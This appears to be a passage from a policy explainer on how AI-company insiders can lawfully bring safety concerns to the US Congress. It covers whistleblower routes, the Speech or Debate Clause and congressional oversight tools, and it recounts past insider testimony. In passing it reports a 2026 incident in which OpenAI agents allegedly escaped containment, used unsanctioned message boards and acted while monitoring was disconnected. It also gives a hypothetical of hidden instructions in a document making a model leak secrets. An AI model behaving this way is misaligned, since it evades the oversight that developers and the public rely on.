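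The House and Senate intelligence committees have the staff and rooms to handle such material, but they restrict who else sees it. The House committee can refuse another representative access to its files or offer only a briefing. A warning about a classified AI system may therefore never reach the members who write AI law.

### What a contractor's employee may lawfully do

More AI company staff are likely to learn classified information. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) has a section on publicly available AI models hosted in classified environments. In 2026, the Senate Intelligence Committee approved a bill that would start a three-year program for the NSA to share intelligence about threats with leading AI developers (*Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026).

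Giving classified defense information to someone not entitled to receive it can bring up to ten years in prison. The law on communications intelligence, such as intercepted messages, exempts information that a congressional committee obtains "upon lawful demand". That exemption would not apply to an engineer who volunteers such information to a senator without a demand.

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 provides a lawful route for employees of intelligence agencies and their contractors. Suppose the engineer adapts a model for the NSA and finds that instructions hidden in an intercepted document can make it reveal other secrets. The engineer would take these steps, which DeVine (2024) describes in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*:

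1. The engineer reports an "urgent concern" to an inspector general responsible for the agency.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible and, if so, to send it to the head of the agency.
3. The head of the agency has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general does not pass it on, or does so inaccurately, the engineer may go to the committees directly. The engineer must first give notice through the inspector general and follow the agency's directions on security.

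While waiting, the engineer may tell a member or aide of an intelligence committee that they filed a complaint and when, but may not reveal its contents.

An urgent concern must involve a serious problem, abuse, violation or deficiency in an intelligence activity, a false statement to Congress about one, or a reprisal for reporting one. A policy disagreement does not qualify. The hidden-instructions flaw would probably qualify, but the explosives result from a consumer chatbot would not unless it affected an agency's work. The complaint no longer has to involve classified information.

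The 1998 law created this route but did not protect the people who used it. Contractors' employees gained protection from reprisals only in 2018, and that protection still has gaps. An agency that revokes a whistleblower's clearance can defend itself by showing that it would more likely than not have done so anyway. The inspector general must keep the complainant's name confidential, but that duty does not apply to a member of Congress or a journalist who learns it.

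The route also depends on officials who may be the subject of the complaint. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence withheld a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president after Justice Department lawyers advised that it was not an urgent concern. Congress later gave inspectors general sole authority to decide that question.

In May 2025, someone filed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, but congressional leaders did not receive it until 2 February 2026. Even then, Gabbard had not given the complainant the security directions needed to meet the committees, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026). Gabbard's office denied holding up the complaint, as Klepper (2026) reported in *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about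 her actions*. The Associated Press reported that the inspector general who first reviewed the complaint had found one of its central allegations not credible. The law lets a complainant approach the committees even if the inspector general is unconvinced, but this complainant could not do so without the directions.

The complainant could not ask a court to enforce the deadlines, because the law bars judicial review. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2026 bill would shorten the wait by requiring inspectors general to give security directions within seven days.

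Employees on classified defense contracts that don't involve intelligence can complain to the Defense Department's inspector general, who has secure channels. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would protect contractors' employees from reprisals ordered by federal employees, according to the Congressional Record's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026). An engineer unsure which route applies can safely ask a committee's security staff how to report a classified concern, as long as the engineer doesn't describe the project.

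### Dangerous information that nobody has classified

Congress has no equivalent system for dangerous but unclassified information. The House security manual recognizes labels such as "For Official Use Only" but does not treat them as classifications, though it warns against sending some material with these labels over unencrypted lines. A company's test results usually carry no government label.

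An aide therefore needs no clearance to read a model's step-by-step advice on growing a pathogen. No general rule requires the aide to lock the document away or record who has seen it. An engineer could email it to a congressional office, and staff could forward it, without anyone breaking a security rule. The engineer could still violate export controls, which cover certain unclassified technical data on weapons and pathogens and can apply when a foreign national receives it.

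A committee can fill part of this gap by agreement. It could name two readers, accept only a paper copy, keep it in a safe and set a date for returning it. The chamber's security office may be able to lend a secure room. But such an agreement has none of the criminal penalties that protect classified information, and a personal office with no safe and one technology aide could hardly carry it out.

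Disclosures about cyber capabilities need a different approach, because a software flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it. If a model has found a way into widely used software, the software's maker or the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency needs the working details. It is enough for the committee to know when the company learned of the flaw, how serious it was and whether the company warned anyone.

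### Model weights and personal data

Members of Congress and their aides need no clearance to receive a trade secret. The immunity for workers who report suspected violations of law in confidence does not clearly cover warnings about dangers that break no law, so a worker's legal risk may depend on which material they include in such a warning.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model and try to remove its safeguards, so an insider should never give them to Congress. A committee would not need a copy of GPT-4 to check William Saunders's claim that OpenAI engineers could have stolen it. An engineer who copied the weights to prove the point would look like a thief and could put the model on a server even less secure than the company's.

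An employee's evidence may include users' personal data. Suppose an employee learns that a chatbot encouraged several users to harm themselves and that managers ignored the reports. The conversations are strong evidence, but the users never agreed to share them with a senator. The federal Privacy Act restricts what agencies do with personal records and does not apply to Congress, but the employee could face claims under other privacy laws, depending on the data and the state. A count of the reports, with dates and managers' replies, would let a committee ask for more without exposing any of the users.

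### Who controls the material after Congress receives it

Committees can keep testimony secret by holding a closed session. In the House, a committee can vote to close a hearing if an open one would endanger national security, compromise sensitive law enforcement information, or violate a law or House rule. Senate committees can also close a hearing to protect certain trade secrets or prevent a clearly unwarranted invasion of privacy, so the Senate's rules fit an AI company's documents better.

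House committees may release evidence from a closed session only by vote, with a majority of members present. A senator who discloses the Senate's confidential business can be expelled, and an aide can be dismissed. The Senate Intelligence Committee can vote to disclose classified material, but if the president objects within five days, the full Senate decides. The House has a similar procedure.

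The rules on closed-session evidence do not protect everything an insider hands over. If an insider gives a document to a representative's personal office, the representative does not need a committee vote to publish it, because no committee received it in closed session. An insider who wants formal limits on publication should give sensitive evidence to a committee and ask it to treat the material as closed-session evidence.

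The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to Congress, so an AI company cannot use it to obtain a committee's file. Congress can lose this protection when it shares the file with an agency, unless it makes clear that it intends to keep control of the file. In *ACLU v. CIA* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the Senate's full report on CIA interrogations remained a congressional record even though agencies had copies, because the Senate committee had made clear early on that it intended to keep control. A committee that sends an AI company's test results to an agency for advice should therefore state in writing that the results remain congressional records.

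### The Speech or Debate Clause

Under the Constitution, members of Congress "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for speech or debate in either chamber. Four cases show how this affects an insider.

In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and placed them in the public record. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protected him and his aide from having to answer questions about the meeting. But the clause did not cover his arrangement with a private publisher, and a grand jury could ask where the papers had come from if its questions did not touch legislative acts. An AI insider who leaks classified information to a senator could therefore be prosecuted, even if the clause protects the senator for reading it aloud at a committee meeting.

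*Doe v. McMillan* (1973) concerned a House committee report on schools in Washington, D.C. that included the absence records, test papers and disciplinary records of named children. The Supreme Court held that the children's parents could not sue the members or committee staff for preparing the report and voting to publish it. The parents could sue the officials who printed and distributed the report if those officials had circulated it more widely than Congress's work required.

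The Supreme Court made a similar distinction for members in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979). Senator William Proxmire had mocked federal spending on a scientist's research into aggression in monkeys, and the scientist sued for defamation. The Court held that the Speech or Debate Clause protected the senator's speech in the Senate but not his press release and newsletters, even though they repeated much of it. By the same reasoning, a senator who reads an AI company's test results on the Senate floor is immune, but the clause probably does not cover posting them on social media.

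The company might still have trouble suing over the post. Under a 1988 law, the United States replaces a federal employee as the defendant when the employee is sued over something done within the scope of their job, and nobody can sue the United States for libel. In *Council on American Islamic Relations v. Ballenger* (2006), a federal appeals court applied that law to a congressman's remarks to a reporter.

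The fourth case tested whether a company could find out which of its documents Congress had. Merrell Williams, a former paralegal at a law firm for the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, had copied the company's confidential documents, and copies reached Representatives Henry Waxman and Ron Wyden. The law firm sued Williams, and Brown & Williamson joined the case and subpoenaed the two congressmen for the documents. In *Maddox v. Williams*, a federal trial judge in Washington blocked the subpoenas (Greene, 1994).

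The appeals court agreed. In *Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp. v. Williams*, Judge Silberman (1995) reasoned that the documents Congress is examining give clues to what it may do next. The company argued that *Gravel* allowed it to trace a source, but Silberman replied that *Gravel* involved a grand jury, not a private lawsuit.

Silberman did not approve of the copying. He assumed the documents were stolen and left open whether Congress could withhold stolen property from its rightful owner. He also suggested that prosecutors might be able to charge a member who knowingly received such property. Members and aides can lose their immunity if they take part in an illegal seizure, so an aide should never ask an insider to copy files without permission.

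Other appeals courts give congressional documents less protection. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the Speech or Debate Clause* (2017), the Third and Ninth Circuits hold that, at least in criminal cases, the clause stops prosecutors from using these documents as evidence but not from seeing them. The Ninth Circuit covers California, where most leading AI companies are based.

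All of this protects Congress, not the person who brought it the documents. The company can still question the insider under oath, search its own computers and sue. The clause can also hurt the insider's case. If an employer says it did not know about the disclosure when it fired an engineer, the engineer probably cannot force a senator to produce a letter that would prove otherwise. Insiders should therefore keep their own record of when they contacted Congress, without keeping company documents they have no right to hold.

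An insider also cannot easily stop a member from releasing the material. A newspaper may have to pay damages for breaking a promise to a source (*Cohen v. Cowles Media*), but no court could hear a claim that a senator broke such a promise in a floor speech. The immunity applies whatever the member's motive, though members still answer to their own chamber and to voters, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Speech or Debate Clause* notes. The immunity would also defeat a company's request for an order to keep its trade secrets out of the speech.

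### Breaches of congressional systems

A careful office can still lose material to hackers. In November 2024 the Library of Congress told lawmakers that an adversary had accessed emails between congressional offices and some Library staff, including some at the Congressional Research Service. The emails dated from January to September that year. An aide who had emailed the service to ask for an explanation of an insider's technical claim could have exposed the claim.

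A year later the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation, confirmed that hackers had entered its systems. The office's network holds private communications with lawmakers and their staff, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Congressional Budget Office Systems Hacked, Probe Underway* (2025). The Record's *Congressional Budget Office implementing new security controls following cyberattack* reported that the chairman of the House Budget Committee blamed a "complex foreign actor".

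The next reported breach came closer to the offices an AI insider might contact. In January 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, had entered email systems used by staff of the House committees on China, foreign affairs, intelligence and the armed services. Stanford FSI's *When Congress gets hacked* treats the breach as established. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and a Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations unfounded (*China hacked email systems of US congressional committee staffers, FT reports*, 2026).

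None of these breaches is known to have exposed a whistleblower, but they give insiders good reason to keep names, test results and dangerous details out of ordinary congressional email. An agency's unclassified system may be no safer. In November 2026 hackers breached one used by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, though a person familiar with the incident said it did not affect classified systems (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*).

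### Ways to disclose less

An insider can often give Congress enough to act on without handing over the most sensitive material. The engineer could begin by telling a committee the title and date of the explosives report, the system that stores it and the team that wrote it. A version number and page count would help staff notice if the company later produced a shorter report. This method exposes no instructions for making explosives and requires no copying, but the company may delete the report before the committee asks for it. Even a title can be secret if the work is classified.

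If the committee needs more before it will act, the engineer could write a summary from memory, stating, for example, that the model gave dangerous answers to 72 of 100 questions, that testers tried each question ten times, and that the company published only the result for one attempt. This summary contains nothing a bomber could use, but it may contain trade secrets, and staff have to trust the engineer's memory until they obtain the records.

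A redacted document is stronger evidence. For the explosives test, the committee could ask the company for a table of scores with the model's answers removed. Whoever prepares it must delete the hidden text and the file's history, because a black box drawn over a sentence may leave the words in the file. Redaction can also remove evidence the committee needs. If the dispute is over whether an answer was dangerous, an expert has to read the answer.

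The expert could read the full report at the company's office or in a secure room at the committee, and take notes on how serious the answers were without copying them. Reading at the company's office keeps the dangerous text out of Congress's systems, but it lets managers see which pages interest the committee. Staff can hide their interest by also reading several reports unrelated to the engineer's warning.

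## What Congress can do with a disclosure

If an office believes the engineer's account of the explosives test, Congress can gather evidence, publicize it and send it to agencies that have enforcement powers. Congress cannot give a fired engineer their job back, fine the company or stop the release of the model unless it passes a law.

| Tool | Who can use it | Usual time | What the company may refuse |
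|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Any member | Two or three weeks to the deadline | Everything |
| Staff interview | Any office, though committees get more cooperation | Weeks | The interview, or particular questions |
| Document request | Any member | Weeks to months | Everything |
| Hearing | A chair; the minority can add witnesses | At least a week's notice | The invitation |
| Subpoena | A committee majority, or a chair if the rules allow | Weeks if the company cooperates, a year or more if it fights | Demands outside the committee's authority; individuals may also refuse to incriminate themselves |
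| Referral | Any member or committee | Months to years | Whatever the agency cannot compel |
| GAO study | Any member, with priority for committee leaders | Often a year or more | Usually its records, unless it receives federal money |
| Legislation | Any member can introduce a bill; both chambers must pass it | Months to years, and most bills fail | Nothing, unless a court strikes the law down |

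### Tools that depend on cooperation

A company can ignore a letter from a member of Congress, answer only some of its questions, or reply with links to its own blog. Lying is riskier because the federal false-statements law covers replies to a committee's investigation, though probably not replies to one member acting alone. A false answer is therefore more likely to break the law if the questions come from a subcommittee chair who has opened an investigation.

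In a staff interview, investigators question an executive or engineer in private, often with a transcript. They can spend hours on details that a senator with five minutes at a hearing would have to skip. Committees can arrange these interviews fairly quickly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, arrived for one with members of two House committees on 1 December 2026, about a month after news reports raised national security questions about him. Most interviews are voluntary, but if a witness refuses, the committee can usually subpoena them for a deposition, which is questioning under oath.

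A document request lets staff check what people tell them. Without a subpoena, the company chooses what to send. But an executive who deletes requested records to keep them from a committee risks prosecution for obstruction, even if compliance with the request was voluntary.

Only the majority can schedule an official hearing. In August 2026 Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led 18 members in asking the Republican Speaker to hold open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies, according to *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Once a chair calls a hearing, House rules let the committee's minority members demand at least one day for their own witnesses, and most Senate committees have a similar rule. The minority could use that day to hear from the engineer.

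### Subpoenas and contempt

A company has few grounds for refusing a congressional subpoena. Trade secrecy is not an excuse, a corporation has no right against self-incrimination, and a committee may reject a claim of attorney-client privilege. The company can still argue that the subject lies outside the committee's authority. The two sides usually negotiate which documents the company will hand over and when, and a committee in a hurry may settle for less than it demanded.

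Criminal contempt is slow, and it punishes the witness without producing the evidence. The House voted to hold Steve Bannon in contempt in October 2021, but he did not enter prison until July 2024, about 18 months after the committee that wanted his testimony disbanded. Each chamber can also detain a person who defies it, but neither has done so since the 1930s.

The Senate has a better option against a company. Under section 1365 of Title 28, it can ask a federal court in Washington to order compliance without the Justice Department's help. In October 2015, a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed the head of Backpage, a classified advertising website, for records of how it screened advertisements for sex trafficking. He refused, and the Senate voted 96–0 the following March to go to court. A judge ordered him to comply in August 2016, ten months after the subpoena. An AI company could release several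 new models in that time. The House has no equivalent statute, but it can vote to sue.

### Referrals, studies and laws

Congress can refer the evidence to an agency that can act on it. The Federal Trade Commission could pursue a company that deceived customers about a model's safety, and the Securities and Exchange Commission could pursue one that deceived investors. Neither agency has to take the case, and neither could act on a danger if the company broke no law.

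GAO is more useful for a problem that several companies share, such as selective reporting of safety tests. It gives requests from ranking members the same priority as requests from chairs, which makes it one of the minority's better tools. A GAO study produces findings and recommendations, not orders, and may come out long after the model that prompted it has been retired.

Unlike the other tools, legislation could require tests before release, let an agency block a model, and give fired workers a right to reinstatement. Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar proposed one of the strongest bills in September 2026. It would ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, ABC News reported.

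A new law could do little about past conduct, because the Constitution forbids Congress to make an act criminal after the fact or to punish a named party without a trial. But Congress can restrict a particular company's product to prevent harm. In *Kaspersky Lab v. Department of Homeland Security* (2018), a federal appeals court upheld a ban on federal agencies' use of one company's software, because the ban protected government systems and did not amount to punishment.

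### OpenAI's answers in 2024

OpenAI has received more letters from Congress about safety and whistleblowing than most AI companies, and its replies show how much a letter can achieve on its own. On 22 July 2024, Senator Brian Schatz, three other Democrats and the independent Angus King wrote to Sam Altman. They asked whether OpenAI would keep its promise to spend 20% of its computing resources on safety research (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). The Whistleblowers Blog's *Following Whistleblower Disclosure Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* reports that they also asked about employee agreements that might have kept workers from reporting risks to regulators.

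OpenAI replied in nine days, well before the 13 August deadline. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the company had opened an anonymous "Integrity Line" for staff in March. He said the company had voided the non-disparagement terms of all current and former employees. He added that the employee handbook banned retaliation and allowed reports to any "national, federal, state, or local government agency".

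A fired employee could quote that reply against the company. But Congress is not an agency in the ordinary sense, so the wording does not clearly cover a call to a senator. Altman also posted on 1 August that OpenAI would give at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. That was looser than the original 2023 promise, which reserved the computing power for research on controlling superintelligent AI.

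Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan sought details of how these policies worked in practice. In their letter of 8 August (Office of Senator Warren, 2024), they asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board and whether OpenAI had penalized anyone who used it. They also asked which document would prevail if the handbook conflicted with an employment agreement, and who could overrule a safety review. They requested a list of every time a product had bypassed safety protocols.

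Those questions required numbers and records, so pointing to a new policy would not answer them. The deadline was 22 August, and it is unclear whether OpenAI answered. The lawmakers could not force it to, and neither could Senator Grassley, who had written separately about the company's agreements a week before they did.

### The inquiries after the Hugging Face breach

The breach of July 2026 brought a much larger round of inquiries, some of them bipartisan. On 3 August, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chair and Democratic ranking member of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, jointly asked OpenAI for a briefing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026).

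#### Casar's questions and OpenAI's reply

A week later Casar and 28 other House members sent OpenAI 23 questions and asked it to publish the logs of the incident. The letter, from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), asked among other things:

- whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned of such an incident;
- what had happened in reported cases of disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests;
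- how OpenAI had classified the models' dangerous capabilities before testing them;
- whether it had told law enforcement or any government agency.

OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week after the deadline. Two days later Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient. By his account, OpenAI referred him to a conference presentation, a blog post and reports by other organizations, and did not release the logs. It did not answer the questions about monitoring and classification or name any law enforcement body or agency. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but declined to describe or count them. Casar set a new deadline of 15 September.

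The reply was still useful. Casar conceded that it revealed security errors by OpenAI and by the makers of software the company relied on, and the footnote gave other lawmakers a subject to pursue.

OpenAI's reply to the question about warnings left out the two employees who had warned executives about poor monitoring. According to Constantin, the October letter from House Democrats, citing *The New York Times*, said executives had told the employees that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI could argue that a complaint about monitoring is not a warning of "such an incident". If either employee had told Casar's staff about the exchange, Casar could have asked about it directly, and OpenAI would have found it much harder to leave out.

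#### The senators' questions in September

Senator Richard Blumenthal's letter of 9 September drew on an OpenAI employee's remark to *TIME* that similar incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company. Blumenthal asked for a list of every incident in which agents had escaped containment and acted without authorization. He also asked what OpenAI had withheld from the outside investigators at METR and Redwood Research, and when the board's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches. He wanted answers by 24 September, but as a member of the minority he could not compel them.

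Josh Hawley was in a stronger position because he chaired a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that on 10 September he opened an investigation, sent Altman 16 questions and requested a wide range of documents by 1 October. He accused OpenAI of letting tests continue after it knew that its agents were misbehaving. The International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026) quoted passages in which he wrote that the company had known by May that the agents were using unsanctioned message boards, and alleged that in early July its leaders rebuilt a compromised server and approved a restart "without understanding what the agents were doing".

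Senator Chris Van Hollen instead asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to judge the risks of OpenAI's models. Technical specialists would then have seen the evidence, but this request also depended on the company's consent.

OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans responded that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. Hawley objected that the report "redacted many important details". A subpoena for the unredacted version could have settled that dispute, but none to OpenAI had become public by early December. Hawley held his hearing on 30 September, the day before his deadline, without Altman.

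Journalists and outside researchers kept finding incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed, including ones involving a German-language wiki and an Australian health insurance site. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article critical of OpenAI, cites a member of Congress who accused the company of "refusing to tell" lawmakers about other incidents.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

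On 1 October *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the breach, and that Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. Wang was a program manager on the safety team. All three were potential witnesses for any committee looking into OpenAI's safety practices.

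OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it added that an internal investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they had disclosed, and that it does not dismiss employees for raising concerns, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026). It said they had violated "clear" policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the breach.

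The researchers give a different account. Korbak said a manager told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations. Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she said its technical staff had failed to remove it when she asked.

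In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say they do not believe they dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. They write that Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and that Wang opened a sensitive email and reported doing so within minutes. They also say that while Korbak was working on the breach investigation, OpenAI was still developing its policies for it.

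Some of this disagreement may be about what the rules allowed. If the rules for dealing with evaluators were unsettled, Korbak could have thought an exchange was routine when the company considered it a violation. But OpenAI says the policies were clear. An investigator would need the written policies in force that summer, the messages, any approvals from managers and evidence of how the company treated other employees who had done similar things. OpenAI has published none of these.

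Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked for part of this evidence on 29 October. They wanted to know what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep the company's most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place.

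As far as is known, OpenAI had not publicly answered by the 13 November deadline or by early December, though it may have replied privately. Even a complete answer would not have given the researchers their jobs back. A promise from Altman could have helped those still at the company, but the lawmakers had no way to enforce it.

### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a 56–44 Senate majority. When the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, they will take over the committee chairs and the power to subpoena. *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026), guidance from the law firm K&L Gates, predicts that investigations will increase and that the choice of committee leaders will affect the risk to companies.

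OpenAI may therefore be legally required to answer questions it could ignore in 2026. If Blumenthal becomes chair of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, he could subpoena OpenAI for answers to his seven questions. Casar would still need a committee chair to act for him. Hawley will lose his chair, and his Democratic successor will decide whether to continue the investigation and pursue his unanswered requests.

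New chairs will not be able to act on the first day, because House committees must first organize and adopt their rules. Any House subpoenas from the old Congress will also have lapsed. An insider who is working with Democratic staff could use the weeks before the committees can act to agree on the scope of a friendly subpoena. An insider who has worked only with Republicans should ask whether they will share the case with the new majority, and on what terms.

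AI safety will also have to compete for lawmakers' attention. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what lawmakers have said they will investigate, including AI companies, data centers, government surveillance and Elon Musk's businesses. The newest entries in late November concerned Nvidia. The incoming Speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the company's conduct.

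Committees may not have enough staff to do all of this well. They have just over half as many staff as at their peak in the early 1990s, according to Lenhart (2026), in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*. She blames the shortage for shallow investigations, in which committees send a letter, issue a press release and stage a hearing for social media instead of conducting interviews and requesting documents. In the case of the explosives test, a short public exchange could not establish why the company had published only the lower of its two results.

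The election changes Congress's power to investigate far more than its power to legislate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats will need votes from at least four Republicans. They are also well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto.

### Proposals for an AI committee

Several committees share responsibility for AI, and some lawmakers want a committee devoted to it. This could be a select committee, which one chamber creates for a particular purpose, or a joint committee, which has members from both chambers. The resolution that creates the committee determines whether it can issue subpoenas or send bills to the floor. Many such committees can only study a subject and report on it.

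A single AI committee could employ people who understand model testing, and insiders would know where to go. A disclosure to it would count as a report to Congress under laws such as Sarbanes-Oxley. Without subpoena power, though, it could do little more with the explosives result than Casar did with his 23 questions. It could also give other committees an excuse to leave AI alone, including those that write the labor and securities laws insiders rely on.

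Jeffries declined in October to rule out a select committee on AI, but Lau and colleagues note a report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Van Hollen, who backed a joint committee, lost the race for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer has not said whether he supports a joint committee.

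## What earlier corporate insiders achieved by testifying

Insiders from the tobacco industry helped bring about a 2009 federal law on cigarettes, and a former Boeing manager testified a year before Congress tightened the rules for approving aircraft. Since 2021, insiders from social media companies have given Congress far more internal documents than those witnesses did, but no federal law appears to have resulted.

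| Insider and date of testimony | What the insider brought | How Congress obtained it | What happened to the insider | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele, April 1994 | First-hand accounts of secret nicotine research at Philip Morris | Regulators found them; the company released them from secrecy | Lost their laboratory ten years earlier; no known lawsuit over the testimony | Settlement with the states after four and a half years; federal law after 15 |
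| Edward Pierson, December 2019 | Warnings he had sent about Boeing's 737 factory | A House committee invited him | Had already retired | Aircraft certification law after one year, mostly about other failures |
| Frances Haugen, October 2021 | Tens of thousands of pages from Facebook | Her lawyers supplied redacted copies | Had already left | A children's safety bill that passed only the Senate |
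| Peiter Zatko, September 2022 | A detailed complaint about Twitter's security | His lawyers sent it to agencies and Congress | Twitter had already fired him | No known law |
| Arturo Béjar, November 2023 | Instagram survey results and emails to executives | He approached lawmakers and the press | Had already left | More support for the same children's safety bill |
| Sam Salehpour, April 2024 | Allegations about how Boeing assembled two aircraft models | A Senate subcommittee opened an inquiry and invited him | Still worked at Boeing; alleged earlier retaliation | More whistleblowers and two more hearings; no known law |
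| Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, September 2025 | Accounts of suppressed research on children at Meta | Lawyers gave Congress documents from them and four others | Had already left | No known law |

### DeNoble and Mele before the Waxman subcommittee

Philip Morris hired Victor DeNoble in 1980 to help find a substitute for nicotine that would have the same effect on a smoker's brain without harming the heart. He and Paul Mele ran a laboratory in Richmond, Virginia, where rats pressed a lever to give themselves nicotine. They wrote a paper on the results for the journal *Psychopharmacology*, but the company made them withdraw it. Deseret News' *Firm forced withdrawal of 83 study on nicotine* quotes Jack Henningfield, a government addiction researcher who thought the withdrawal had set the field back by at least six years.

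DeNoble gave his account of the laboratory's closure in *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, prepared for a later federal lawsuit against the industry. In November 1983, a senior executive watched the rats press the lever and asked whether this meant nicotine was addictive. A company lawyer told DeNoble not to answer. The following April, Philip Morris closed the laboratory, and DeNoble learned that his work conflicted with the industry's position in litigation.

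A confidentiality agreement bound DeNoble for life. When he and Mele presented some of their findings at scientific conferences in 1986, a company lawyer sent two warning letters and in the second threatened action over any further breach. DeNoble then withdrew the nicotine paper from the journal a second time.

Investigators from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) contacted DeNoble in about February 1994, before Congress did, and he told them about the agreement. In March he met staff of Henry Waxman, a California Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee on health. That month FDA commissioner David Kessler told the subcommittee that a tobacco company had suppressed a study of nicotine. Waxman then released the paper and announced that he would ask the heads of seven tobacco companies to testify, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported.

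They appeared under oath on 14 April. William Campbell, the chief executive of Philip Morris USA, denied that the company had suppressed evidence of addiction. He noted that DeNoble had published other papers on nicotine and that the withdrawn paper reported no physical dependence when the rats stopped receiving nicotine, according to the transcript in Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco*. But DeNoble later testified that his study finding no withdrawal symptoms was the only one the company had encouraged him to publish.

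Members of the subcommittee asked Campbell to release DeNoble and Mele from their confidentiality agreements, and he agreed. He had just denied suppressing their work and could hardly have refused without undermining that denial. The subcommittee was also showing that it would use its powers. *Cigarette Chiefs Steadfastly Deny Smoking Kills* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) reports that the head of R.J. Reynolds faced the threat of a subpoena when he refused to hand over trade secrets. Public questioning thus freed DeNoble and Mele to testify without the friendly subpoena that many insiders need, and the company's consent protected them against a later claim for breach of contract.

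The two scientists testified on 28 April about the search for a nicotine substitute and the efforts to hide it, such as bringing animals into the building at night. According to the Roanoke Times (1994), a Philip Morris executive replied that every industrial laboratory keeps secrets from competitors. DeNoble also said that the company had never used the substitutes and that he did not know why. His evidence showed that Philip Morris had studied nicotine's effects on the brain in detail, but did not establish that the company adjusted nicotine in its cigarettes to keep people smoking.

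### Jeffrey Wigand's different route

Jeffrey Wigand became the better-known tobacco insider, but he gave most of his evidence to regulators, journalists and a court. He had headed research at Brown & Williamson, which fired him in March 1993. That September the company stopped his severance pay and health insurance. One of his daughters had a serious medical condition, and he signed a stricter secrecy agreement to get the benefits back.

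Congressional staff asked Wigand to testify in early 1994, and he told them he would need a subpoena. In *Testimony of Dr. Jeffrey Wigand before the House Subcommittee on Workforce Protections* (2007), he recalled telling the company about these contacts, as his agreement required. Two anonymous callers then threatened to harm his daughters if he cooperated with anyone. Nobody has shown that the company arranged the calls, but the agreement had forced him to identify himself as a possible witness before he had any protection.

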